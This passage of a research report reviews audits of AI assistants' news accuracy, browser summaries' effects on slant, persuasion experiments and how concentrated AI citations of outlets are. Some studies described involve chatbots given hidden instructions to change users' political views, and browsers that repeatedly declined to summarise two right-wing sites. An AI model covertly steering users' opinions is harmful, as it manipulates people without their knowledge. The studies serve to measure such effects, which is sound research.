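When it announced the study, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No second international round seems to have appeared in 2026. The nearest thing to a regular check is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated rules as current, or the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

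Asking the same question daily can also show that a chatbot answers it correctly on some days and wrongly on others, which a one-off audit cannot detect.

### The Tow Center's search test

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar, reported an earlier and harsher result. They ran their test in February 2025 for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. They took excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They then checked by hand whether each of the 1,600 responses gave the right article, publisher and address.

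The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, showed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions but also more incorrect ones, because they declined less often. Grok 3 supplied 154 links that led to error pages.

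Few people use a chatbot to trace a paragraph back to its article, as Columbia Journalism Review acknowledges. The researchers chose only excerpts whose original article appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, which shows that the task was possible but also guaranteed that Google would pass. Some of the publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, though a tool could still have answered that it didn't know. The researchers ran each query once.

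The products have changed a lot since this test. Copilot declined more of the test's queries than it answered, and Gemini declined many that touched on politics, but in the broadcasters' audit three months later neither refused more than a few. Grok's results on the BBC questions a year later suggest that its search has also improved. Bad links lasted longer, and journalists at the Norwegian broadcaster NRK still got invented web addresses from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT in the early summer of 2025. The 60% figure is therefore a useful baseline for early 2025, but it is a poor guide to how the products perform now.

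### Why 45% flawed and 90% correct can both be true

The broadcasters and Suzgun and colleagues, who ran the test with BBC questions, differed on nearly every choice an auditor makes.

| | EBU | Suzgun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they graded | A whole written answer | One fact, chosen from five options |
| What lost marks | Errors, poor sourcing, missing context, opinion given as fact | The wrong option |
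| Questions | Real searches, some with no single right answer | A detail from that day's news |
| Date of answers | May–June 2025 | February 2026 |
| Product | Free apps | Developer interfaces with search on |
| Graders | Journalists | Automatic scoring |

Suppose that both teams grade the same 100 answers to questions like the one about the closed swimming pool. The numbers here are invented.

| What the answer is like | Answers | Test of one fact | Broadcasters' criteria |
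|---|---|---|---|
| No serious fault | 55 | Right | Pass |
| Main fact right, links don't support the text | 22 | Right | Significant issue |
| Main fact right, another claim seriously wrong | 8 | Right | Significant issue |
| Main fact right, misleading omission | 7 | Right | Significant issue |
| Main fact wrong | 8 | Wrong | Significant issue |

One team reports that 92% of the answers were correct and the other that 45% had a significant issue, and neither has made a mistake. A third team might count individual claims. If each of the 100 answers contains ten claims, and the 16 answers with a factual error have one false claim each, that team could report that 98.4% of claims were true.

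*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with web search on 3,135 political and current-affairs prompts, using the versions available on 10 May 2026. An AI model split each answer into separate checkable claims, and an AI judge checked each one.

| Model | Answers with a false claim | Claims per answer | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
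| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

About 4.3% of Claude's claims were false, but 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim. The second figure is higher because a small error rate adds up over the many claims in an answer, as it does over a week of questions. If false claims were independent of one another, an answer with 17 claims, like Claude's, would have about a 53% chance of containing at least one. The actual figure is lower because false claims tend to occur together in the same answers. At the same rate, and again assuming independence, an answer with only five claims would contain an error about 20% of the time. Grading whole answers therefore penalises models that write more. Grok had a smaller share of false claims than Claude but more answers with an error.

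The judge's verdicts are less certain than scores given to a decimal place might imply. Human experts who checked the same claims agreed only moderately, scoring 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They mostly disagreed about how strictly to read a claim, such as whether the evidence justified the words "most states". The judge also tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted, although a senior fact-checker who reviewed more than 200 of those cases found that 60% involved a real error or ambiguity. The judge ran partly on GPT-5.5, which also ranked first among the four systems tested. Wilde and colleagues tested the judge against human experts, but a model may be less likely to detect errors that it would make itself.

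Part of the gap between 45% and 90% comes from the criteria used to judge the answers. In the EBU's figures, counting only accuracy problems cuts the share of flawed answers from 45% to 20%. The type of question explains more of the gap. On the World Cup question, which has one short and settled answer, 91% of the answers had no significant issues other than sourcing.

The five answer options also matter. Without them, the models that Suzgun and colleagues tested got about 29% of the answers wrong, more than the 20% that the broadcasters reported for accuracy problems. The comparison is rough, because the Suzgun team's questions asked for precise details and one of its models was old and weak. But it suggests that the two teams do not disagree much about how often the facts are wrong.

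These two audits can't show how much of the remaining difference is progress, because the later one used newer models, accessed them differently, and changed both the questions and the grading. Measuring progress would require putting the broadcasters' questions to current products and having journalists grade the answers by the old criteria.

### Can broadcasters grade their rivals fairly?

Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers. The EBU published its results while pressing European and national regulators to enforce existing laws on AI companies, and it wants publishers to have more control over their content. Its members therefore had a reason to grade strictly. Some of the criteria, such as the one for opinions wrongly attributed to broadcasters, protect the broadcasters more than the reader.

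To guard against this, the organisers published the criteria and the counts, hid the assistants' names from the graders, and had staff check that every significant issue was backed by clear evidence. They also reported the improvement from 51% to 37%, even though it did not help their case.

Using 271 graders helps offset one person's harshness, but not a leaning that all of them share, and all of them worked for broadcasters and knew that a machine had written the answers. The EBU describes briefings and consistency checks but doesn't report how often two journalists gave the same answer the same mark. That figure would matter a good deal here, given how much the experts in the NewsBench test disagreed.

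Audits by people outside broadcasting are a better reply. Full Fact also found outdated answers and missing caveats, though its overall judgement was milder. Wilde and colleagues, who work mainly at a company that evaluates AI systems, found false claims in 9% to 43% of answers, depending on the model. The broadcasters' figure of 20% for accuracy problems falls well within that range. Their 45% is harder to confirm because sourcing problems make up the largest part of it, and the added instruction may have inflated those.

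None of these audits graded articles by human journalists in the same way, so they don't show how a newspaper story would score. The EBU accepts that all media occasionally make errors of this kind, but argues that news organisations have procedures for admitting and correcting them. That is a real difference, because usually only one person sees an assistant's wrong answer, and no one publishes a correction. Auditors could test how human journalism compares by cutting broadcasters' own stories to the length of an AI answer, mixing them with the AI answers without labels and having the same journalists grade everything.

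Assistants do fairly well against search engines, which are an easier comparison. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* that chatbots passed on fewer falsehoods uncritically than search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results fared worse. The broadcasters left Google's AI Overviews out of their audit because Google often showed none for their questions. The British government's AI Security Institute tested readers instead of answers, and found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used an internet search. That experiment covered one country, one election and short sessions.

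## What a summary changes in a story and in its readers

The audits so far graded answers to questions, and to answer them the product first had to find the news. A browser that condenses the article already open on the screen skips that step, so any difference between the story and the summary comes from the summarising.

### What three browsers did to 13,777 articles

For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected political articles from 15 American outlets, a third of them left-leaning, a third centrist and a third right-leaning. In February and March 2026, their script opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and asked for a summary in the browser's default way. All three browsers produced a valid summary for 13,777 articles, or 41,331 summaries in total. The researchers compared each summary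 with its article on 11 measures of accuracy, political slant, emotion and writing quality, and looked for differences across 19 topics.

GPT-5.5 checked each summary against its article sentence by sentence. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the other 14.7% contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted. Edge did best, with 88.3% supported, followed by Comet (83.4%) and Chrome (76.6%). The outlet's politics made almost no difference.

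The researchers read 880 sentences from 90 summaries and sorted the 163 that failed. One unsupported detail was enough to fail a sentence, so the seriousness of the failures matters as much as their number.

| Fault | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribution | 51 | The summary credited officials with details that came from one campaigner |
| Overstatement | 37 | The summary stated outright what the article only implied |
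| Imprecise wording | 27 | "Few attempts" at reconciliation became none |
| Accurate background from outside the article | 19 | The summary added that two stock indexes were Indian |
| Text from elsewhere on the page | 19 | A place name came from the title of a video |
| Invention | 9 | The summary mentioned a Michigan court case that the article did not |
| Correction of the article's own mistake | 1 | The summary gave the right title for a book |

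Added background, text from elsewhere on the page and the one correction did little harm. Excluding them, about 14% of the sentences had a real fault, usually a small one. Only nine sentences (1%) were inventions, but each was in a different summary, so one summary in ten contained something made up. By this test, only 42% of Comet's summaries, 25% of Edge's and 12% of Chrome's had no faults.

This is better than the broadcasters' finding that 45% of answers had a significant issue, and the missing search step probably explains much of the difference. The measure is also narrower, because a sentence-by-sentence check cannot detect omissions. A summary that left out the main point of the story could still score 100%.

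### Less slant and less anger

Another model, GPT-5.2, rated the articles and summaries for slant, anger and fear, and a separate program rated them for negativity. The table shows the share of texts without each quality.

| | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ideological slant | 60.8% | 74.8% | 67.9% | 62.7% |
| Not negative | 50.9% | 64.7% | 65.0% | 61.7% |
| No anger | 40.5% | 79.8% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
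| No fear | 22.4% | 34.7% | 28.2% | 27.6% |

The summaries were more neutral than the original for 30.8% of articles with a left or right slant. They toned down anger in 56.1% of angry articles, negativity in 34.8% of negative ones and fear in 21.2% of fearful ones. Changes in the other direction were rarer. About 5% of neutral articles received a slanted summary (the researchers' figure of 2.6% appears to be an average of leftward and rightward shifts), and 2.3% of articles without anger received an angry one, but fear appeared in the summaries of 11.7% of articles that had none. In an average browser, the summaries reduced the slant of about 1,650 slanted articles and added slant to about 440 neutral ones.

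Roughly seven in ten slanted articles therefore kept their slant, and Comet hardly changed the overall share of neutral text. Some of the softening may also be measurement error. In a check on 25 articles and their summaries, GPT-5.2 agreed with a human rater about slant 80% of the time. Neutral is the most common rating, so if the model wrongly rated an article as slanted, it would usually rate the summary as neutral, and the summary would appear to have softened the article. Measurement error is a poor explanation for the differences between browsers, though, because all three summarised the same articles.

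Edge showed the largest of those differences, softening 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet softened articles from the two sides at about the same rate. But all three browsers toned down praise of Republicans (41.2% of such articles on average) more often than criticism of them (22.6%). For Democrats, the two figures were nearly the same.

Xia and colleagues read a small sample to find out why. Praise often lies in framing and choice of quotations, which a summary easily drops, while criticism is often the substance of the article. Articles critical of Republicans also tended to focus entirely on that criticism. This explains part of the gap, but Edge also seems somewhat biased. It introduced its text as a "neutral" summary for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones.

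The results don't cover the most partisan outlets. The researchers dropped two right-wing sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers kept declining to summarise them.

### What goes missing along with the slant

Qualifiers are among the first things summaries drop. MSNBC published a 20-paragraph article on "DOGE dividend checks", a promised payout to Americans from government savings, with quotations from both sides and detailed arithmetic. The summaries opened by stating that the payments would almost certainly not happen. The article made the same claim, but it sounded harsher without the build-up. Another reporter wrote that a fire was under control and then described how it had started. The summaries put the outbreak first, and the model rated them as more fearful even though the facts were the same.

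Summarisers sometimes group speakers together, so if one person said X and another said Y, the summary may attribute both claims to both people. That was the most common fault in the sample, and it matters in politics, where the news is often who made a claim. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested an extreme case by passing a news article through 100 successive AI rewrites. Readers of the original answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the final version. The main facts survived, but supporting details and attribution mostly disappeared. One summary does far less damage, but the pages that assistants draw on may already be rewrites.

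A summary can lack local detail because there was little local reporting to summarise. Research described in Columbia Journalism Review found that questions about American counties with little local journalism, such as those about crime figures, produced shorter and vaguer AI Overviews that relied on large databases. The text might be accurate, but a reader would have no way of knowing that a local reporter could have added more.

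It is harder to judge whether a summary should remove alarm, because emotional tone can tell readers how urgent or important an event is, as Xia and colleagues point out. Their ratings cannot distinguish anger at a hospital that hid patient deaths from anger stirred up to attract clicks, though removing the first makes a story worse and removing the second makes it better. On immigration, crime and the Middle East, summaries also added fear to calm articles about as often as they reduced it in fearful ones.

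The summaries were clearer than the originals for about 80% of the hard-to-follow articles. They also removed clickbait or sensationalism from 87% of the articles that used it, though only 2% did. However, for 78% of the most vivid articles, the summary was less engaging. That may suit readers who find politics exhausting, but readers who would have been drawn in by a good story may stop at the summary.

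### Apple's false headlines

The shorter a summary is, the more easily it can lose a word that changes the meaning. In late 2024, Apple began showing one-line summaries of news alerts on newer iPhones. One of them, displayed as if it came from the BBC's app, falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Willison (2024) records another case, in which a *New York Times* headline about an international arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, became "Netanyahu arrested". Willison says a small model running on the phone itself wrote these lines, so they are little evidence about the larger models in browsers.

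The BBC complained in December, and Apple replied in January, promising an update to make the role of AI clearer, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. After more criticism, Apple switched off notification summaries for news and entertainment apps. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that Apple kept summaries for other apps but put them in italics and added a warning about errors.

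Apple brought back news summaries with iOS 26 in September 2025. Users who choose them see a red warning that summarising "may change the meaning of the original headlines", according to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*. A footer on each summarised alert names Apple's AI as the author. 9to5Mac reported that Apple had apparently improved the model too, but had said little about how. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, iOS 27 still offers notification summaries and lets users pick which alerts to include.

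### Can one summary change an attitude?

People who worry about the effect on readers tend to combine three claims: that a single summary can change someone's opinion, that repeated exposure changes it permanently, and that people who rely on summaries end up worse informed. The evidence is strongest for the first.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone assigned the same topic saw the same twelve results, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. A control group saw only these results. The other four groups also saw a summary of about 100 words, which covered only the benefits or only the harms and appeared at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o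 wrote the summaries from the results on the page, so they added emphasis but no new information.

People who saw a summary of benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher than the control group on a six-point scale, and people who saw a summary of harms rated it 0.40 points lower. The two groups' ratings were more than three-quarters of a point apart, although both had looked at the same search results. Each shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which researchers usually call a small effect.

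Effects on policy support were less consistent. A summary of harms moved people about a third of a point towards its side on questions such as whether the state should restrict sales of raw milk, and shifted their own intentions by a similar amount. A summary of benefits had no clear effect on either. Putting the summary at the top strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on policy support or intentions.

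Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in reading time between people who saw a summary and people who didn't, so extra attention is an unlikely explanation. The finding is consistent with people reading the summary in place of some of the results, as many do on a real search page.

The researchers deliberately made their summaries one-sided, so the experiment shows what such summaries can do. Ordinary summaries often cover both sides, and the browser study suggests that they usually reduce slant. People also could not click on the search results, the topics were about health, and the survey followed immediately. Benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew less about the topic, and people who trusted AI more shifted further on several measures.

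Open persuasion by a chatbot has larger effects, and a warning can weaken them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a model instructed to change their minds about a political issue. A short notice beforehand cut the change in opinion by about half. It explained that companies or users can prompt such models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The notice did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. Apple's red warning is about mistakes rather than attempts to persuade, so it may not work in the same way.

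### Does repeated exposure change minds for longer?

A small slant repeated every day could in theory have a larger effect than a single conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The participants used the researchers' own chatbot for four weeks to get used to it and then for eight more, and were paid for holding at least ten conversations a week.

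One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale of three questions, the hidden effect was just detectable, at 0.034 standard deviations compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The hidden effect did not appear to grow across weekly surveys.

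The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically gave it 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity explains only part of the result, because people whose habits led to more than twice as many mentions did not shift their views any more than others did. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

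Reading AI news summaries could be more influential than this, because someone who asks why a government fell has already chosen the subject, and any slant will reach them in a text about that subject instead of in a passing remark. On the other hand, most summarisers have no instructions to change the reader's mind, and political talk with chatbots is fairly uncommon. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

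Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a side test in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A single directed conversation can therefore have an effect that lasts some weeks, but the evidence that repeated exposure changes people lastingly is weak. Even a one-point shift could matter in a close election if it went the same way for many voters. Xia and colleagues measured the text but not its effect on readers, so whether months of calmer, blander summaries change readers is unknown.

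### Do summaries leave people worse informed?

What a summary changes in its readers depends on what they would have read otherwise and on what researchers test. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that people remembered more facts from an AI summary than from human-written text. In their first experiment, 193 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 in a text of about 500 words, written either by ChatGPT or by experts for a university blog. The second experiment had about 1,900 participants, added a student protest movement and used Wikipedia articles for comparison. In both, readers of the AI text answered more questions correctly. Neither telling them that AI had written it nor giving it a political slant changed that advantage, which appeared across levels of income and education.

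However, the design favoured the AI text. In the first experiment, the researchers gave ChatGPT the test questions and answers and told it to cover them, to make sure its text contained the necessary facts. In ordinary use, a summariser has no list of the facts its readers will need. The participants also answered straight after reading, so the results don't show what they would have remembered a week later.

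Researchers from Wharton and New Mexico State ran seven experiments with more than 10,000 people and got the opposite result. Participants used a chatbot or an ordinary web search to learn about subjects such as gardening, health or scams, then wrote advice on them. Chatbot users learned faster, but their advice contained fewer concrete facts and was more alike, according to Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources*. Independent readers also found it less helpful. The gap remained when both groups saw identical facts, and when one group used Google's AI Overviews and the other its ordinary results, Dataconomy reports. The researchers think people understand a subject better when they have to find, interpret and combine the material themselves.

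Both results can be right. All of Karell's participants read a single text, and the clearer text was easier to remember. In the Wharton experiments, the alternative was searching through several pages, which takes more effort and teaches more. Asking a browser to shorten an article is closer to Karell's study, and stopping at an AI Overview instead of opening three links is closer to the Wharton experiments.

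The reader's skill and the length of the text matter too. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a 2025 study by Etkin and colleagues in which strong readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, perhaps because summaries omit details that such readers would have used. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) compared three ways of presenting science. News articles took the longest to read and taught the most, while tweets took the least time and taught much less. None of the tweets was an AI summary of a news story, but the result suggests that people lose some learning when they save time by reading something shorter.

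AI can also correct false beliefs. In the experiment behind *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether news items were real, discussed them with a chatbot and judged again. The conversations reduced belief in false items but built no lasting skill at telling true from false. The general claim that summaries make people worse informed is therefore unproven, but there is good evidence for the narrower claim that people who take a ready-made answer instead of searching learn less about the subject. Some of them may not have searched otherwise, and a short answer probably leaves them better informed.

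### Whether readers notice errors

All of this assumes the summary is accurate, and readers may struggle to tell when it isn't. About a third of Americans who get news from chatbots find it hard to work out what is true, according to a 2025 survey that Suzgun and colleagues cite. Users can report only the errors they notice, and some of those may not be errors.

Research still lacks an experiment that plants errors in news summaries and counts how many readers catch them. The Apple case is a poor guide to how often readers would, because journalists knew what the original headlines had said. Most people who read an alert don't, and those who read a summary in a browser can skip the article that would expose the mistake. Karell and colleagues found that clear, fluent text helps people remember true facts, and it probably helps them remember false ones too.

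## Which outlets AI answers cite

Most people who read a summary never open the article behind it, so the links are often their only sign of which newsroom did the reporting. In the February 2026 test on BBC stories, Suzgun and colleagues counted between 1.3 and 4.0 links per answer, depending on the model, whereas the first page of an ordinary Google search lists nine or ten results. The links also mostly go to the same outlets from one answer to the next, which limits how widely they spread attention, though the range of outlets varies by assistant.

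### How to measure concentration

Regulators who review mergers use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of each owner's percentage share of a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a single owner has an HHI of 100², or 10,000, and a market split among many small owners has an HHI close to 0. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of owners, which is the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same HHI.

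Suppose four outlets with separate owners receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a country's visits to news sites, and an AI assistant gives them 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of its links. The HHI for visits is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, or 3.3 effective owners. The HHI for links is 3,600 + 625 + 100 + 25 = 4,350, or 2.3 effective owners, so the links are 1.45 times as concentrated as the visits. Mergers also raise the index. If the two smallest outlets came under one owner, their visits would count as 30² instead of 20² + 10², and the HHI for visits would rise to 3,400.

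The index often suggests a different level of concentration than a simple count of owners would. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, identified 215 owners of news sites in Britain and 26 in Turkey, yet Britain's HHI is higher, at 1,877 against 1,360. The BBC receives 40% of the British visits they could assign to an owner, which accounts for 1,600 of the 1,877 points.

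### Citations compared with visits

Carragher and Carley traced the owners of 9,761 news outlets through Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, added estimates of each site's visits, and calculated the HHI for 77 countries. They then did the same with citations, using data from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. Ahrefs counts how often five AI systems cite each site when they answer questions that Google lists under "People also ask". For each country, the researchers divided the HHI of a system's citations by the HHI of visits to the same outlets. The table gives the ratio for the median country.

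| System | Citations relative to visits, by outlet | By owner | Countries where citations were more concentrated, by outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 | 65 of 76 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 | 59 of 76 |
| AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 | 60 of 76 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 | 61 of 76 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 | 51 of 76 |

Every system's citations were more concentrated than visits in most countries. Grok's were only slightly more concentrated once the researchers grouped outlets by owner. The increase in concentration tended to be larger where ownership was more dispersed.

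The systems' rankings of outlets also resemble one another more than the outlets' popularity with readers would explain. Within a country, the typical correlation between a system's ranking and the ranking by visits was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The most cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries. If popularity were the only thing two systems had in common, their rankings should correlate at about 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.26, but the actual correlation between them was 0.65.

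Popularity therefore doesn't fully explain why the systems cite the same outlets. Part of the reason may be the test, since Ahrefs draws its questions from one collection, and a question about share prices will lead any system to business papers. Errors in the estimates of visits would also make the 0.26 figure too low.

Carragher and Carley list other limits. Ahrefs keeps its questions private and weights them towards English and the United States. Only 1,653 of the 4,584 news sites that the systems cited have a known owner, and countries with poor ownership records may look more concentrated than they are. Some extra concentration may be unavoidable when an answer has so few links. If an assistant always cites the three best matches, the outlet that always ranks fourth is never cited, though readers may visit it nearly as often as the third.

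More links don't guarantee more variety. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four assistants. ChatGPT cited the most sources, an average of 14.7 per answer, but spread its citations least evenly across sites. Copilot cited an average of 8.4 and spread them most evenly. These figures cover all kinds of sites, not only news.

Carragher and Carley repeated their main comparison with data from AI Search Arena, a site where people put a question to two AI systems and pick the better answer. About 40% of its questions are not in English. Citations were again more concentrated by outlet than visits were, with a ratio of 1.76 for Perplexity and 1.60 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the data covered only 31 countries for Perplexity and 13 for GPT-4o. The researchers say their AI results are best read as hypotheses to test with data collected over time.

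*Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI models with Google News on 24 topics, every day for a week in May 2025. Each model was asked for the ten latest articles on each topic. Google News returned an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic, compared with 15.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 13.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.1 for GPT-4o mini. The gap between Gemini and Google News could be due to chance, and only GPT-4o mini spread its links across outlets significantly less evenly than Google News did. These are old models, and the test excluded sport and local news.

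### If every search went through AI Overviews

In October 2026 Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. Carragher and Carley estimate that the merger raises the HHI of American news visits by 9.9%. They also modelled a scenario in which all visits from unpaid search results passed through Google's AI Overviews and were divided among outlets in proportion to the Overviews' citations. In that scenario the American HHI would rise by 33.3%. The effective number of owners would fall by a quarter, compared with about 9% for the merger. The HHI would rise in 49 of the 67 countries they could test, by 26.3% in the median country.

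This is a scenario, not a forecast, partly because Google shows Overviews on only some searches. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in spring 2026 and got an Overview on 13.7% of them. The calculation also assumes that visits follow citations, but readers click on roughly one AI citation in twenty, according to research that Carragher and Carley cite. If search sends far fewer readers to news sites, concentration will depend more on which sites people visit directly.

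The two changes also differ in kind. A merger gives one company power over two newsrooms, including the ability to combine them or change their editors, whereas an Overview that often cites CBS gives the owner of CBS more visibility but no say over anyone else's reporting. The comparison is still useful for scale, because regulators closely examine mergers of this size but have no similar procedure for changes in how an AI system picks its links.

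### Each assistant has its own favourites

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) also uses data from AI Search Arena, covering 366,087 citations in answers that 12 models gave between March and May 2025. Only 9% led to news outlets. The table shows where those citations went.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited | Reuters, 22.8% | indiatimes.com, 4.3% | BBC, 3.2% |
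| Second | Associated Press, 12.2% | Forbes, 2.5% | Yahoo, 2.7% |
| Third | Financial Times, 7.0% | Al Jazeera, 2.5% | 163.com (Chinese), 2.0% |
| Share of the top 20 outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Different news outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |

Models from the same company cited nearly the same outlets in nearly the same proportions, with similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.99 out of 1. Models from different companies scored 0.11 to 0.58. Switching models within ChatGPT would therefore have changed the sources much less than switching to Perplexity.

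This is consistent with the finding that AI systems rank outlets alike, because Yang's similarity score depends mostly on the few outlets with the most citations, while a rank correlation counts every outlet in a country equally. In the four-outlet example, a second assistant might give 25% of its links to the first outlet, 60% to the second, 10% to the third and 5% to the fourth. The two assistants would cite different outlets most, yet their rankings would correlate at 0.8 because both put the same outlets at the bottom. Each assistant's citations would have an HHI of 4,350. Someone who used both equally would get a mixture with an HHI of about 3,740, which is less concentrated than either assistant's citations but still more concentrated than the visits.

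Using a second assistant therefore adds some variety, as Carragher and Carley also conclude. Asking the same one again adds much less. When Minici and colleagues repeated requests to GPT-4o mini, the sets of links typically scored 0.8 out of 1 for similarity. Telling the models that the reader was young or old, rich or poor, or on the left or right did not significantly change the study's main results.

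### The missing BBC

AI products can differ widely in how often they cite the same outlet. In October and November 2025, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions written by a Claude model to four products and analysed more than 2,500 links. According to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), the BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet, appeared in none of the answers from ChatGPT or Gemini, but in 52.5% of AI Overviews and 36% of Perplexity's answers. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) lists each product's most cited news source.

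| Product | Most cited news source | Share of the product's news links |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | BBC | 41% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% |
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% |

On average, the top source received four times as many links as the next. Among other large papers, ChatGPT cited the *Telegraph* in 4% of its answers, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none.

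The BBC received 41% of news links in AI Overviews, close to its 40% share of British news visits, so on this point Google's summaries matched the audience's existing habits. ChatGPT's top source had a smaller share, and its concentration index (HHI) could well be lower than that of British news visits, but ChatGPT left out the BBC, the outlet Britons use most. The index measures how unequal the shares are without identifying the outlets that hold them, so it can't replace a list of outlets.

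IPPR calls its test small. Google produced an Overview for only 61 of the questions, and the think tank was arguing for collective licensing and a BBC-led AI news service. But its main finding agrees with other evidence. In the February test, every question came from a BBC story, yet GPT-5 linked to the BBC in 0.2% of its answers and Grok 4 in 28.5%.

### Short lists of mostly reliable outlets

A narrow set of sources may still be accurate. OpenAI had the most concentrated news citations in Yang's data, but 96.2% of them went to outlets rated high-quality, compared with 92.2% for Google and 89.7% for Perplexity. The ratings combine several organisations' judgements. Minici and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini, which drew on the narrowest range of outlets of the three models they tested, returned more factually reliable outlets than Google News. A cautious editor might also rely on Reuters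 and the Associated Press, and many small papers print the agencies' stories anyway.

AI answers cite outlets from a narrow political range. Yang rated outlets by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter. Most citations went to outlets in the centre, between 14.5% and 26.3% to left-leaning ones, and at most 1.2% to right-leaning ones. Audits of ordinary search engines have found a similar lean, so AI may not have created it. Compared with Google News, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned slightly more right-leaning outlets and Gemini slightly more left-leaning ones.

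Users put little pressure on companies to vary their sources. Yang examined 1,534 comparisons in which users picked the better of two AI answers that both cited news. Neither the quality nor the politics of the outlets significantly affected their choice, but users picked longer answers more often.

### Why the lists differ

An assistant can cite only what its search finds. For *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent several systems 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google. The 100 sites that AI Overviews cited most overlapped by 68% with the 100 that appeared most in Google's ordinary results. For GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's search, the overlap with Google's results was only 25%. GPT-4o mini drew on encyclopedias and news agencies and almost never cited social media, which Google's systems cited often. Still, in the trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran,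 29.8% of the sites cited in AI Overviews were absent from the first page of results for the same search.

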